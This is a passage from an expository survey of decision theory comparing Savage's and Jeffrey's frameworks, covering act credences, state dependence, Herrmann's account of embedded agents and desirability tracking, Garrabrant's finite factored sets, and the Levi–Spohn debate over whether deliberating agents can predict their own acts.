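This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that credences mean nothing beyond their role in preference. It doesn't trouble Spohn, who holds that credence and utility are theoretical notions, which can be meaningful without being definable in terms of preferences. Jeffrey's supporters can't easily raise this objection, since preferences don't determine a unique probability function in his theory either.

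R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz tried in 1971 to combine dependence with a theorem about preferences. In their theory, unlike Savage's, an act has outcomes only in the states that are compatible with it. Someone who takes the plane cannot have a car crash on the way, so "fly" needs no outcome in states where there is one. If the exam states are the four combinations of act and result, studying has outcomes only in the two where she studies. Its expected utility is the average over those two, with their credences rescaled to add to 1:

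U(study) = (0.45 × 3 + 0.05 × (−7)) / 0.5 = 2.

Spohn points out that 0.5 is the probability of the states in which the agent studies, and concludes that the model contains hidden act credences. The arithmetic is also the same as Jeffrey's.

Luce and Krantz preferred another reading, which Fishburn explains with a traveller going from New York to Boston by air or bus. One set of states covers everything relevant to flying, and another covers everything relevant to taking the bus. One state from each set obtains whatever the traveller does. The theory also ranks combinations such as "this airline or that bus line", and weights the two parts by the probabilities of the two sets of states. These weights can hardly be the traveller's credences about whether they will fly or take the bus. If there is only one airline and one bus line, and the traveller prefers to fly, their credence in flying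 should presumably be 1, but the theory requires both weights to be above zero. Luce and Krantz therefore interpret the weights as the probabilities that an outside event, such as a coin toss, would select the plane or the bus.

That reading removes the act credences by adding a coin that isn't part of the traveller's problem. Spohn suggests another reading. An act with outcomes in only some states is an ordinary act, valued as the agent would value it after learning that one of those states obtains. An example is flying, as the traveller would value it once she knows the weather is foul. But then the acts on offer must have outcomes in every state, as Savage said, and Luce and Krantz's theory allows no more dependence than his. Its main advance is to let the value of an outcome vary with the state. So although Luce and Krantz have the better theorem, Fishburn's model is the better example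 of dependence without act credences.

### Ranking acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem has a drawback too, because it requires the agent to have preferences among all the functions from states to outcomes. Herrmann notes that ten states and ten outcomes already give ten billion functions. The exam example has four states and four outcomes (studying or skipping, combined with passing or failing), so there are 4⁴, or 256, functions, and the student can perform only two of them.

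Another 14 functions would have her study in some states and skip in others. She could not carry out most of these plans without knowing which state she was in, but they still make sense, because someone who did know could agree to make her study exactly when it would help. Each of the other 240 functions gives her, in at least one state, an outcome that neither act would produce there. For example, one has her skip and pass in the state where she would fail either way.

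The theorem needs these strange functions because of how it measures credence. To find out whether an agent thinks E is more likely than F, we ask whether they would rather have a prize if E is true or the same prize if F is true. Suppose the prize is "skip and pass" and the alternative is "study and fail". To test whether the student thinks "pass either way" is more likely than "pass only if she studies", we must offer her an act that yields the prize in the first state and the alternative in the second. But in the second state she would pass if she studied, so "study and fail" is impossible there, and the test depends on her preferences about something she knows could not happen.

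Jeffrey objected to the gambles in Frank Ramsey's earlier theory, but Herrmann argues that the objection applies equally to Savage. Jeffrey's example is an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and to peace if it does not. To suppose that such an act might be in effect, the agent would have to revise their beliefs about the causes of war and weather so radically as to "make nonsense of whatever judgment he might offer". The preferences they expressed would reflect the revised beliefs, whereas the theorem is supposed to measure the beliefs they have now. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a similar example, in which an agent has to rank an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

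Jeffrey's own theory gets its information from "or" statements, such as the earlier pair about nuclear war, fine weather and a billion dollars. Suppose an agent has the following values and credences, and that no two of these things can happen together.

| | Value | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | −1000 | 0.001 |
| Fine weather | 1 | 0.7 |
| Receiving a billion dollars | 500 | 0.000001 |

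The desirabilities of the two disjunctions are

U(war or fine weather) = (−1 + 0.7) / 0.701 ≈ −0.43

U(war or a billion) = (−1 + 0.0005) / 0.001001 ≈ −998.5.

"War or fine weather" is far better than "war or a billion", although the agent prefers the billion to fine weather. Gambles on a fair coin reverse the order. "War if heads, a billion if tails" is worth −250, and "war if heads, fine weather if tails" is worth −499.5. The gamble with the billion is better at any fixed odds that leave some chance of avoiding war. The preference between the disjunctions shows that the agent thinks fine weather far more likely than the billion, and the agent can form that preference without imagining that a coin toss could cause a war.

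Herrmann describes the difference by saying that Savage's functions represent every possible causal connection between states and outcomes, while Jeffrey's algebra represents only logical connections between propositions. The four combinations of studying or skipping with passing or failing yield 15 propositions that could be true, compared with the 256 functions. (Both theorems in fact need infinitely many objects, so the contrast is in what the agent has to imagine more than in the totals.)

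Defenders of Savage can reply that nobody can choose "war or fine weather" either, so Jeffrey's theorem also relies on preferences that no choice could reveal. Savage's strange functions also help to yield a unique probability function, which Jeffrey's theorem does not. Most importantly, the objection applies to the theorem, not the formula. A student who already knows her credences and values can calculate the scores of her two acts and ignore the other 254, which matter only to those who want to derive credences from preferences.

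### Getting by with fewer acts

Some of the strange functions are not needed even for that purpose. Savage's derivation of utilities assumes that for every outcome there is a constant act, which has that outcome in all states. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, observe that this assumption fails in his own omelet example. A constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to produce a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Replacing the omelet with a sum of money that the cook values equally would avoid the problem, but they think Savage's theory would then lose its main attraction, which is that it can evaluate outcomes other than winnings.

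Gaifman and Liu prove a version of the theorem that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. Savage had already derived probabilities using only two, so the new work is in deriving utilities. Suppose one constant act pays $1,000 and has utility 1, and the other pays nothing and has utility 0. For any act ranked between them, there is some event E such that the agent is indifferent between the act and a bet that pays $1,000 if E occurs and nothing otherwise. The act's utility is the probability of E. If the student is indifferent between studying and a bet with a 0.7 chance of paying $1,000, studying has utility 0.7.

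For an act better than $1,000, one looks for an event E such that getting the act's outcomes if E occurs, and nothing otherwise, is as good as $1,000. If E has probability 0.5, the act has utility 2. Fishburn's earlier theory needed only two outcomes available in every state, but it added lotteries with known odds. According to *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, the new derivation does not need these lotteries.

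The drawback is that the theorem covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes, though Gaifman and Liu think these are enough for the decisions people face. The theorem still requires preferences among acts that combine one act's outcomes in some states with another's in the rest. The student may therefore have to rank "study where it would help and skip otherwise", but she no longer has to consider passing in states where passing is impossible.

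Even two constant acts are hard to find if the states are all the functions from acts to results. For any prize, there is a state in which every act leads to something else, so no act can yield that prize in every state. Adding an act called "take the $1,000" does not help, because the states then include new ones in which taking it yields nothing. Schipper calls acts of this kind incoherent and shows that every constant act is incoherent. The redescribed states and the theorem with two constant acts are both defences of Savage, but anyone who uses them together must decide beforehand that some of the states can be ignored.

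Schipper examines three ways of dealing with incoherent acts. One is to keep only the states in which every result is available through some act. If the student's results are just "pass" and "fail", this leaves the two states in which studying makes a difference. This approach discards "pass either way" and "fail either way", to which she gives a total credence of 0.4, and nothing in her preferences justifies treating them as impossible.

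Another option is to keep all the states but only the coherent acts. In Schipper's example, someone may or may not own a firm, and ends up with either $100 or nothing. There are four states and 16 functions, of which four are coherent. Four acts allow six comparisons, far fewer than Savage assumed an observer would have. The observer also can't infer from preferences the probability of a state in which only one result is available, since all the coherent acts give that result there.

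For an agent who maximises expected utility, the missing probability makes no difference to any choice. It can matter under more cautious rules. Suppose an agent is unsure which of two probability functions to use and judges each act by the lower of its two expected values. Act *a* pays $132, $0 or −$36 in three states, and act *b* pays $36, $60 or −$36. One probability function gives each state 1/3, and the other gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The lower expected value is $24 for *a* and $20 for *b*, so the agent chooses *a*. If the agent leaves out the third state, where both acts pay the same, and rescales the other probabilities, the lower expected value becomes $44 for *a* and $48 for *b*, so the agent chooses *b*.

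The remaining option is to accept incoherent acts, as Savage did. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage that the theory allowed nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". Savage answered that he found such acts fanciful but not nonsensical, and was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". Schipper has some sympathy, noting that real contracts are sometimes inconsistent and end up in court. But it is much less clear how an experimenter could offer someone a choice between two incoherent acts, or what the choice would show. Schipper concludes that all three approaches limit what choices can reveal about beliefs.

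The choice of constant acts also affects which credences the theorem yields. *State-Dependent Utilities* shows that the same preferences can have different representations that treat different acts as constant. In its currency example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 125 yen tomorrow, and the agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the first rate holds and receiving a dollar if the second does. If a dollar has the same value at both rates, each rate has probability 1/2. But the agent must also be indifferent between receiving 100 yen at the first rate and 125 yen at the second. If a yen has the same value at both rates, and values are proportional to amounts, the probabilities are 5/9 and 4/9. Savage's probability function is therefore unique only relative to a choice of constant acts, which reduces his advantage over Jeffrey.

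### Credences that Savage's theorem leaves out

Even if all these difficulties were solved and the theorem delivered a unique credence for every set of states, it would give no credence to the student's studying, which is not a set of states. It would also give no credence to her passing, because in the state "pass only if she studies", whether she passes depends on what she does. We could use the theorem to find that she gives this state a credence of 0.6, but not to find how confident she is that she will pass.

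Dropping act–state independence does not by itself make acts propositions. If even one state leaves open whether she studies, "she studies" is not a set of states. A theory that evaluates acts by comparing their outcomes in the same state needs at least some states that leave open which act is chosen.

This matters most for philosophers who use Savage's theorem to explain what credences are, or to prove that a rational agent's credences must obey the laws of probability. People seem to have credences about whether they will eat dinner tomorrow, which depends partly on what they decide to do. If so, the theorem covers only some of a person's credences. The rest could violate the laws of probability without affecting any preference the theorem considers. One could explain the remaining credences another way, for example by how they respond to evidence, but it would then be odd if evidence had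 no part in explaining the credences the theorem does cover.

A defender of separation can accept that the theorem is incomplete. It was designed to explain choices, and the student can choose correctly without a credence that she will study or an overall credence that she will pass. The defender could instead deny that the student has these credences while she is deliberating, in which case the theorem leaves nothing out. But neither the redescribed states nor Fishburn's model shows that deliberating agents lack such credences.

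## The case from agents that are part of the world they model

A student who says she will probably end up at the blues festival is predicting her own behavior. Savage's framework has no place for this prediction, though she may not need it to choose well. The omission still matters to some researchers because they want to model an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and such an agent has to reason about its own actions too.

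### Dualistic and embedded agents

Textbooks on artificial intelligence usually describe an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors, such as eyes or cameras, and acts on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. One can then treat the agent as a function that takes everything it has perceived so far and returns an action. In 2019 the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant called such agents dualistic. Herrmann explains that a dualistic agent stands outside its environment, interacts with it only through fixed channels, and can act intelligently without a model of itself.

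An extreme example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of those environments can contain it. Hutter proved that AIXI performs very well in computable environments, but an environment that contained AIXI would not be computable.

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models, and no fixed boundary separates the two. The world can affect it other than through its senses, and it can affect the world other than through its chosen actions. Herrmann gives the example of an agent that heats up as it thinks. If its task is to keep a room cool, it has to account for the heat from its own deliberation.

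Savage's table resembles the dualistic picture because the world determines the column, the agent chooses the row, and the two combine only to produce the outcome. Jeffrey rejected this division. In his view, agents are part of nature, so their acts are "ingredients in states of nature" (quoted in Schwarz 2020, *Objects of Choice*).

Real embedded agents also have limited time, memory and energy. Herrmann sets these limits aside and assumes an ideal reasoner that has a credence in every proposition it can consider. No physical agent could be such a reasoner. The argument for Jeffrey's framework is therefore about whether an agent can coherently picture itself as part of the world. It gives no reason to think that a real agent would find Jeffrey's theory easier to compute with than Savage's.

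### Richness and austerity

Herrmann proposes two conditions on any model of an agent that regards itself as part of nature:

- **Richness:** the model includes everything the agent reasons about, including the agent itself, and the agent has the same kinds of attitude towards propositions about itself as towards any others.
- **Austerity:** the model contains nothing that the agent regards as impossible.

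Both conditions depend on what the agent believes, not on what the world is like. An agent's model can include angels if the agent thinks there may be some, but not if the agent is certain there are none.

Savage's framework fails the richness condition because it assigns no credences to acts or to anything that depends on them. Its states can still include many facts about the agent, such as whether the student has a good memory, as long as those facts do not depend on what she does.

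Herrmann finds a second failure of richness in how Savage's agent is supposed to use its preferences. The agent ranks all acts in advance and then chooses the highest-ranked one available. The model doesn't represent how the agent learns which acts are available, although learning this could change its other beliefs. For example, those beliefs would change if the agent learned that Jeffrey's act linking nuclear war to rain was available.

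Savage's theorem also fails the austerity condition, because it requires preferences among acts that the agent thinks nothing could bring about. His formula does not need those preferences. The lack of act credences is harder to avoid because it is part of the framework. Fishburn's model has the same problem, because its acts are labels without credences.

Jeffrey's framework does better on both counts. "I study" is in the algebra with everything else, and so are more complicated propositions such as "I study, and by Friday I am confident of passing". The algebra has to be closed only under "not", "and" and "or", so the agent never has to imagine causal connections that it rejects. And since every possible proposition has a positive probability, the agent never has to evaluate something it is certain is false. (This makes trouble for acts that the agent is certain it will not perform.)

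The richness condition has less force against someone who denies that deliberating agents have credences about their current acts. Herrmann regards this denial as a return to dualism, because the agent then has opinions about everything in nature except the act it is about to perform. His objection is a reason to look for an account of deliberation that includes act credences, but it does not show that a satisfactory one exists.

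### Options that come from outside the model

Herrmann argues that Jeffrey's theory does not fully meet the richness condition either. In 1977 Jeffrey described deliberation as "a matter not only of clarifying your preferences, but of identifying your options". His theory represents the preferences but takes the list of acts as given.

Herrmann presents this as the latest in a series of gaps that decision theorists have been closing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an agent's utilities from its preferences, but they took the probabilities as given. Savage derived the probabilities as well, and Jeffrey reduced the objects of preference to logical combinations of propositions. All of them left the modeller to specify what the agent controls. An agent that models itself should be able to work this out from its own beliefs about how it fits into the world.

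### Desirability tracking

Suppose the student learns that her friends are planning a picnic on Saturday. Sunshine on Saturday becomes more desirable to her, but she does not think it any more likely. If she learns that her favourite band is playing at the festival, going to the festival becomes more desirable, and she also becomes more confident that she will go. Herrmann proposes this difference as a test. An agent takes itself to control which member of a partition is true if its credences in the members follow their desirability as it learns more.

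Herrmann's main example borrows its characters from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. Fighting is worthwhile if Apollo is alone, but not if his sister Artemis joins him. Hyperion can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, who is never wrong but might not answer. He will fight unless she says that Artemis will join Apollo.

Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to Hyperion, fighting Apollo alone is worth 10, and fighting both gods is worth −6. If Phoebe is silent, Hyperion will think Artemis is as likely to join as not.

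| Phoebe's answer | Artemis | Credence | Hyperion | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She will join" | joins | 0.3 | stays at home | 0 |
| "She will not join" | stays away | 0.3 | fights | 10 |
| None | joins | 0.2 | fights | −6 |
| None | stays away | 0.2 | fights | 10 |

Hyperion's credence that he will fight is 0.7 before he asks. It falls to 0 if he hears that Artemis will join, and rises to 1 if he hears that she will not or hears nothing. If he hears nothing, fighting is worth 2 on average, so he is right to fight. He is unsure what he will do only because he is unsure what he will learn. Herrmann counts getting relevant information from any source as learning, so Hyperion also learns when he finishes a relevant calculation in his head.

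In the formal condition, L(E) is the proposition that the agent learns E and nothing more. E and L(E) are different propositions, since Artemis may join without Hyperion finding out beforehand. His credence in fighting is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 given that she joins, but 0 given that he learns she will join. The agent may already be certain of E, in which case L(E) means that the agent learns nothing.

A partition satisfies *strong desirability tracking* if, for each member A, there is some E the agent might learn such that

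1. U(A and E) > U(B and E) for every other member B, and
2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

In addition, any E the agent might learn that satisfies the first clause for some member must also satisfy the second for that member. In other words, each act could turn out to be the best, and the agent is certain to perform an act if it learns something that makes that act the best.

For staying at home, E is "Artemis will join". Staying at home is then worth 0 and fighting is worth −6, and Hyperion is certain to stay at home if he learns E. For fighting, E is the proposition he is already certain of. "Artemis will not join" does not work because Hyperion fights whenever Artemis stays away, so "Hyperion stays at home and Artemis does not join" has probability zero and hence no desirability. Before he learns anything, U(fight) = (0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 6) / 0.7, or about 5.4, which is more than 0, and if he learns nothing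 he is certain to fight. Herrmann takes this to show that fighting is Hyperion's default.

The first clause requires one act to be strictly better than the others. If two acts tie for best, the agent's reasoning does not determine which of them it performs. Herrmann concludes that the agent controls whether it performs one of the two, but not which one.

### Partial control

People often have only some influence over what they do. Suppose Hyperion has a temper and does not entirely trust himself. He thinks he will fight with probability 0.2 if he hears that Artemis will join, 0.9 if he hears that she will not, and 0.7 if he hears nothing. His overall credence that he will fight is now 0.61.

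For partitions with two members, *weak desirability tracking* replaces the second clause with

P(A | L(E)) > P(A | E).

Learning E must make the better act more likely than it is given only that E is true, and Hyperion meets this condition. The comparison is with P(A | E) because E may change the probability of the act independently of the agent's reasoning. For instance, if Artemis tends to provoke fights, a fight may be more likely when she comes, whatever Hyperion decides.

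| What he learns | Better act | Probability if he learns it | Probability if it is merely true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis will join | stay at home | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Artemis will not join | fight | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Nothing | fight | 0.7 | 0.61 |

If there are more than two acts, Herrmann also requires that no act other than the best one become more likely. Without this requirement, an agent could pass the test by making the best act slightly more likely, a disastrous one much more likely, and a mediocre one less likely.

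A stricter version adds that learning E must not change the value of the better act, so that U(A and E) = U(A and L(E)). The agent then benefits from the information only by making a better choice now. This condition suits a self-contained decision, but it excludes information that will also be useful later, so Herrmann does not require it in general.

Herrmann's loosest condition, which doesn't mention acts, requires U(L(E)) > U(E) for everything the agent might learn, so that learning a fact is always better news than the fact itself. In the original example, Artemis's joining has a desirability of −2.4, but learning that she will join has a desirability of 0, because the warning lets Hyperion stay at home. The condition is meant for agents that improve matters without being able to say how, but requiring it of everything the agent might learn seems too strong. Silence from Phoebe is worth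 2 to Hyperion, less than the 3.8 his prospects were worth before he asked, even though he responds to it correctly.

### Is tracking the same as control?

Herrmann compares desirability tracking with a principle about learning called reflection, which requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. An agent that expects to learn rationally will satisfy this principle, but an agent could also satisfy it by accident. The loosest tracking condition does not guarantee control, because an agent that simply enjoys knowing things could meet it. Herrmann leaves open whether the stronger conditions are sufficient for control, but assumes they are, to see how much they can explain.

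A small change to the example suggests that they are not sufficient. Suppose that another titan, Oceanus, decides whether the titans will fight. He wants exactly what Hyperion wants, and both hear whatever Phoebe says. Every number in the original table could stay the same. Hyperion's credence that there will be a fight follows its desirability perfectly, so he passes the strong test even though he doesn't make the decision.

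The strong condition also seems to exclude some agents that do have control. One example is the Hyperion who decides for himself, if fighting both gods is worth −20 instead of −6. After silence, fighting is now worth −5 on average, so he will fight only if he hears that Artemis will stay away. He has as much control as before. But because he now fights only after that news, U(fight) is 10, while staying at home is still worth 0. By the first clause, fighting is therefore the better act when he learns nothing, yet he is certain to stay at home in that case. Nothing else he might learn would satisfy the first clause for staying at home either. If he learns that Artemis will join, he never fights, so staying at home has no alternative to be compared with. If he learns that she will stay away, fighting is better.

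Herrmann holds that an agent whose attitudes fail the test does not see itself as in control, but that conclusion is wrong here. The test fails because U(fight) reflects what Hyperion must have heard if he is fighting. It would be better to compare the two acts after Phoebe's silence, but if his control is complete, he is then certain to stay at home, and Jeffrey's framework does not define a desirability for fighting. A repair may therefore need a causal way of evaluating acts, which Herrmann mentions but does not develop. As it stands, desirability tracking is better regarded as a common sign of control than as a definition of it.

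### Adding causal beliefs

Herrmann considers an addition from Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's possible present choices are, for that person, irrelevant to any past event. On this proposal, an agent controls a partition only if its credences in the members are also independent of everything in the past. Herrmann finds this far too restrictive. The student whose revising is a sign that she learned the material last year would not control whether she revises, because her revising is correlated with a past fact.

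A more promising change is to replace the conditional probability P(A | L(E)) with a causal probability P(A \ L(E)), which measures how likely A would be as a result of L(E). This gives the right answer about Oceanus. Hearing that Artemis will stay away makes Hyperion certain that there will be a fight, but it does not cause the fight.

James Joyce had already used causal probability to say what it is for an agent to regard an act as under its control. He calls his condition Efficacy, and Herrmann states it as

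P(A \ dA) = 1,

where dA is the proposition that the agent's deliberations will end in a decision to do A. The spectator Hyperion fails this condition, because no decision of his would start a fight. The Hyperion who fights only after good news satisfies it, because he would fight if he decided to. Efficacy therefore handles both of the cases that cause trouble for desirability tracking.

Joyce also uses Efficacy to argue for act credences. He thinks we need an agent's credences about what it will decide to explain why it acts as it does. If the agent is also certain that it will carry out its decisions, those credences give it credences about its acts.

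Efficacy has to take the agent's causal beliefs as given, whereas desirability tracking uses only credences and desirabilities. Herrmann objects mainly to Joyce's further use of efficacy, which lets an agent regard an act as available even when the agent is certain it will not decide to perform it. Herrmann thinks this violates austerity, but does not object to causal probabilities when the decision has a positive probability. Using causal beliefs also seems a smaller concession if one accepts Skyrms's point that listing acts requires causal judgement anyway. Efficacy at least makes that judgement part of the agent's own view of the world.

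### What an agent can be certain of doing

Efficacy requires the agent to be certain that its decision will succeed. Schwarz argues that we are rarely entitled to such certainty. He is fairly sure that he could raise his arms now, but there is a small chance that his muscles have stopped working. If "I raise my arms" were one of his options, it might score well simply because it rules out his being paralysed, even though wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms.

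Schwarz doubts that it helps to treat deciding to raise them as the real option, and he uses an example of Jeffrey's to explain why. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim as the wind changes, choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "I decide to shoot at the target" is true of nearly all of them, so it doesn't identify the one he chose. He wouldn't understand a description precise enough to identify it, in terms of the forces in each joint. It is therefore hard to find propositions that distinguish all his options and that he could become certain of just by deciding.

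Jeffrey's response was to let an act be an assignment of probabilities to several propositions instead of making one of them true. Herrmann's account of partial control is based on the same idea. Schwarz illustrates it with a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. There may be a wall in the way or the floor may be slippery, so the robot's option is "move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2". Schwarz asks where these probabilities come from. They should change if the robot learns that the floor is wet, so they cannot be a fixed part of its design.

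Schwarz's solution is to add a new element to the algebra for each internal state that can start an action, such as each of the robot's motor commands. These elements do not describe the commands or anything else. The robot becomes certain of one of them when it chooses the corresponding command, and it learns from experience what tends to follow. The 0.8 is then its credence in moving left conditional on the new element, and the robot can revise this credence like any other conditional credence.

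This explains partial control better than weak desirability tracking does, because it separates what the agent settles by choosing from what it only makes likely. But it does not give Herrmann what he wants, because the agent's options are again outside its model of the world. The list of internal states is part of the agent's specification, and the new elements are not ways the world might be. Still, it may be a mistake to expect an agent's options to follow from its beliefs. Which commands a robot can send depends on how its makers built it, and the robot could be wrong about that.

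### Deriving independence from the structure of the model

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of possible worlds, with no division into agent and environment, and looks for ways to break the set into independent parts. A *factorization* is a collection of partitions, called factors, where choosing one member from each factor always picks out exactly one world.

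The exam example can have two factors. One is whether the student studies or skips. The other is how her result depends on studying, and its members are "pass either way", "pass only if she studies" and "fail either way". Choosing one member of each factor gives 2 × 3 = 6 worlds.

"Pass" and "fail" also form a partition of the six worlds, but this partition is not a factor. To work out in general whether she passes, one needs to know both what she does and how she would respond. Garrabrant calls the smallest set of factors that settles a partition its *history*, and uses histories to define two relations:

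- Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- One partition is *before* another if the history of the first is contained in the history of the second.

The student's act is therefore orthogonal to how she would respond, and it comes before whether she passes or fails. This matches Savage's distinction between columns that are suitable as states and those that are not, without anyone having declared anything to be a state.

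Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are probabilistically independent in every distribution in which the factors are independent. Orthogonality therefore depends on the structure of the factorization, and independence under one particular set of credences is not enough to establish it.

Orthogonality is also stricter than causal independence. Suppose again that revising is only a sign of having learned the material last year, because conscientious students do both. Revising and having learned the material are correlated, so they cannot both be factors. A natural model would include conscientiousness as a factor in the histories of both, so they would not be orthogonal, although neither affects the other. They may be orthogonal conditional on how conscientious the student is, and Garrabrant defines conditional orthogonality for such cases.

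The results depend on the choice of factors. A set of six worlds has 61 factorizations, and a partition that is a factor in one may have a complicated history in another. Garrabrant's main aim is to infer from patterns of independence in data which partitions must come before which others, without starting from a list of variables. But he points out that even the right factorization, if it has two factors, does not show which is the agent and which is the environment. Finite factored sets can therefore explain why a state is independent of an act only after someone has specified which partition represents the act.

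In a part of the paper that he calls speculative, Garrabrant also uses orthogonality to define observation without mentioning sensors. One partition represents the agent's options, and another represents everything the agent cares about. The agent *observes* an event E if its options are orthogonal to whether E is true and, in the worlds where E is false, orthogonal to everything it cares about. It can then safely act as if E were true, because its choice cannot affect whether E is true and, if E is false, makes no difference to anything it cares about.

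For example, Hyperion's options could be plans that specify what he will do after each of Phoebe's possible answers. The part about what to do if she says she will join makes no difference unless she says so. An agent observes which of several events is true if its options divide into parts, one for each event, and each part makes a difference only if its event is true.

The definition excludes some cases in which an agent seems to see something. In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over the money after tails. An agent looking at tails cannot treat the heads worlds as irrelevant, because what it is disposed to do after tails affects what it receives in them. By Garrabrant's definition, it therefore does not observe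 the result of the toss. A dualistic model gives the agent an input channel, but under this definition, whether the agent observes something depends on how its choices are connected to the rest of the world.

### Acts the agent has not yet described in detail

When an agent calculates an act's desirability in Jeffrey's theory, the probability of the act cancels out, but the probabilities of the different ways of performing it do not. If studying with a friend would be better than studying alone, the desirability of "I study" depends on how likely the student thinks she is to do each if she studies. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), by Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni, uses this feature and calls credences about one's own acts essential for representing uncertainty about finer acts that the agent has yet to distinguish.

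The paper opens with a dispute between an arborist and a baker over a rare orange. At first both see only two possibilities, dividing the orange or fighting over it. They then realize that "divide the orange" covers several different acts. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so dividing it that way is better for both than an ordinary split.

In the formal model, an agent refines an act A by splitting it into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Beforehand the agent does not know what values u₁ and u₂ it will give these finer acts, or what its credence *q* in B₁ given A will be. But it should not expect reflection to make A as a whole look better or worse. Its current value for A must equal the average it expects to arrive at:

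U(A) = E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂],

where E stands for the expected value. London and Mohseni prove that if A is currently one of the agent's best acts, and the agent thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, then refining A before choosing has a positive expected value, provided that reflection costs nothing.

Suppose studying is worth 2 to the student and skipping is worth −2. She expects to discover that one way of studying is worth 5 and the other −1, but she does not yet know which is which. If she thinks she is equally likely to study either way, the average is 2, which matches the value of studying. After reflection she can choose the way that is worth 5, so she expects to gain 3 by thinking first.

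The size of this gain depends partly on her act credences, because they determine how well she expects to choose without reflecting. Suppose she is 95% confident that, if she decides to study, she will do it in the better way even without reflecting now. Studying is then already worth 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × (−1) = 4.7 to her, and reflection adds only 0.3. The theorem requires *q* to be strictly between 0 and 1, so an agent can never be certain of finding the better way without reflection.

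This gives act credences a practical use, but Jeffrey's framework may not be the only one that can provide it. London and Mohseni suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework and others. Their model takes the list of available acts as an input, so it does not explain where options come from. Refinement can divide the acts on the list, and even a new act can count as a refinement if the list includes a catch-all for acts the agent has not thought of. But the model does not determine which of the finer propositions the agent could make true. The student may realise that "I study" includes "I study and understand everything", and value that outcome highly, without being able to choose it.

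## Whether a deliberating agent can have probabilities for its own acts

Jeffrey's conditional probabilities have P(study) as their denominator, so the student needs a credence that she will study. Herrmann's agent, which pictures itself as part of the world, also needs credences about its own acts. But some philosophers hold that an agent cannot, or should not, have such credences while still deliberating. The best-known defender of this view is Levi, whose paper *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) repeats his earlier slogan for it in the title.

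### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The slogan covers two claims, which Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent who is choosing does not give any of the available acts a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent who is choosing does not give the available acts any probabilities at all.

On the weak thesis, the student can be 90% confident that she will study, but she can't be certain of it. Rabinowicz counts Jeffrey among those who accept this, and Jeffrey's formula requires every act to have a probability above zero. Only the strong thesis threatens his framework, because it leaves his conditional probabilities without a denominator.

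Both claims are usually limited to the acts an agent is choosing among now. The student's friends can have credences about whether she will study. She could have had one herself last week, and she can have one now about what she will do next month. Some defenders think that a deliberating agent cannot have act credences, and others think only that it would be irrational to have them. A milder version, which Rabinowicz finds more plausible, is that the agent still has the credence, but the part of her mind that chooses cannot access it.

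Spohn states the strong thesis as a requirement that an adequate model of a decision contain no credences for acts, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. By acts he means things the agent completely controls according to the model. A model can treat going from one place to another as an act if it ignores every possible obstacle. If the model represents every step of the journey, the agent can have a credence about arriving given the steps so far, and the journey no longer counts as an act.

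### Spohn's two arguments and their corollary

Spohn argues that act credences have no role in choosing. The student needs to know how much she likes each act, which depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she likes those results. It does not depend on how likely she thinks she is to study. Spohn adds that nobody could work out her act credences from her choices or preferences, and that a decision model should contain only beliefs and desires that can be worked out that way.

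Jeffrey could dispute the point about preferences. In his theory the student also ranks "study or skip", and where it falls between "study" and "skip" depends on how likely she thinks she is to do each. But someone who rejects act credences will also deny that she has a settled preference about "study or skip", so this reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept Jeffrey's framework.

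The other argument concerns bets, which usually reveal people's credences. Someone who is 50% confident of rain should pay 1 for a ticket that returns 3 if it rains, but should not pay 96 for one that returns 100. Spohn observes that bets on one's own acts do not reveal credences in this way. Suppose act A is worth 5 to an agent and act B is worth 8, and someone offers the agent a bet on A.

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Gain if A | A with the bet | Best choice |
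|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 9 | take the bet and do A |
| 96 | 100 | 0.96 | 4 | 9 | take the bet and do A |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 7 | refuse the bet and do B |

The agent takes any bet that gains more than 3, because that is enough to make A better than B. It accepts terrible odds in the second row and refuses much better odds in the third. No credence in A would explain this pattern, so the bets do not measure a credence in A.

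People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn thinks such a remark expresses a credence about circumstances. The speaker finds it unlikely that the weather will be warm enough, that fashion will suddenly require shorts, or that someone will offer 1,000 marks for wearing them. Spohn says the remark is out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

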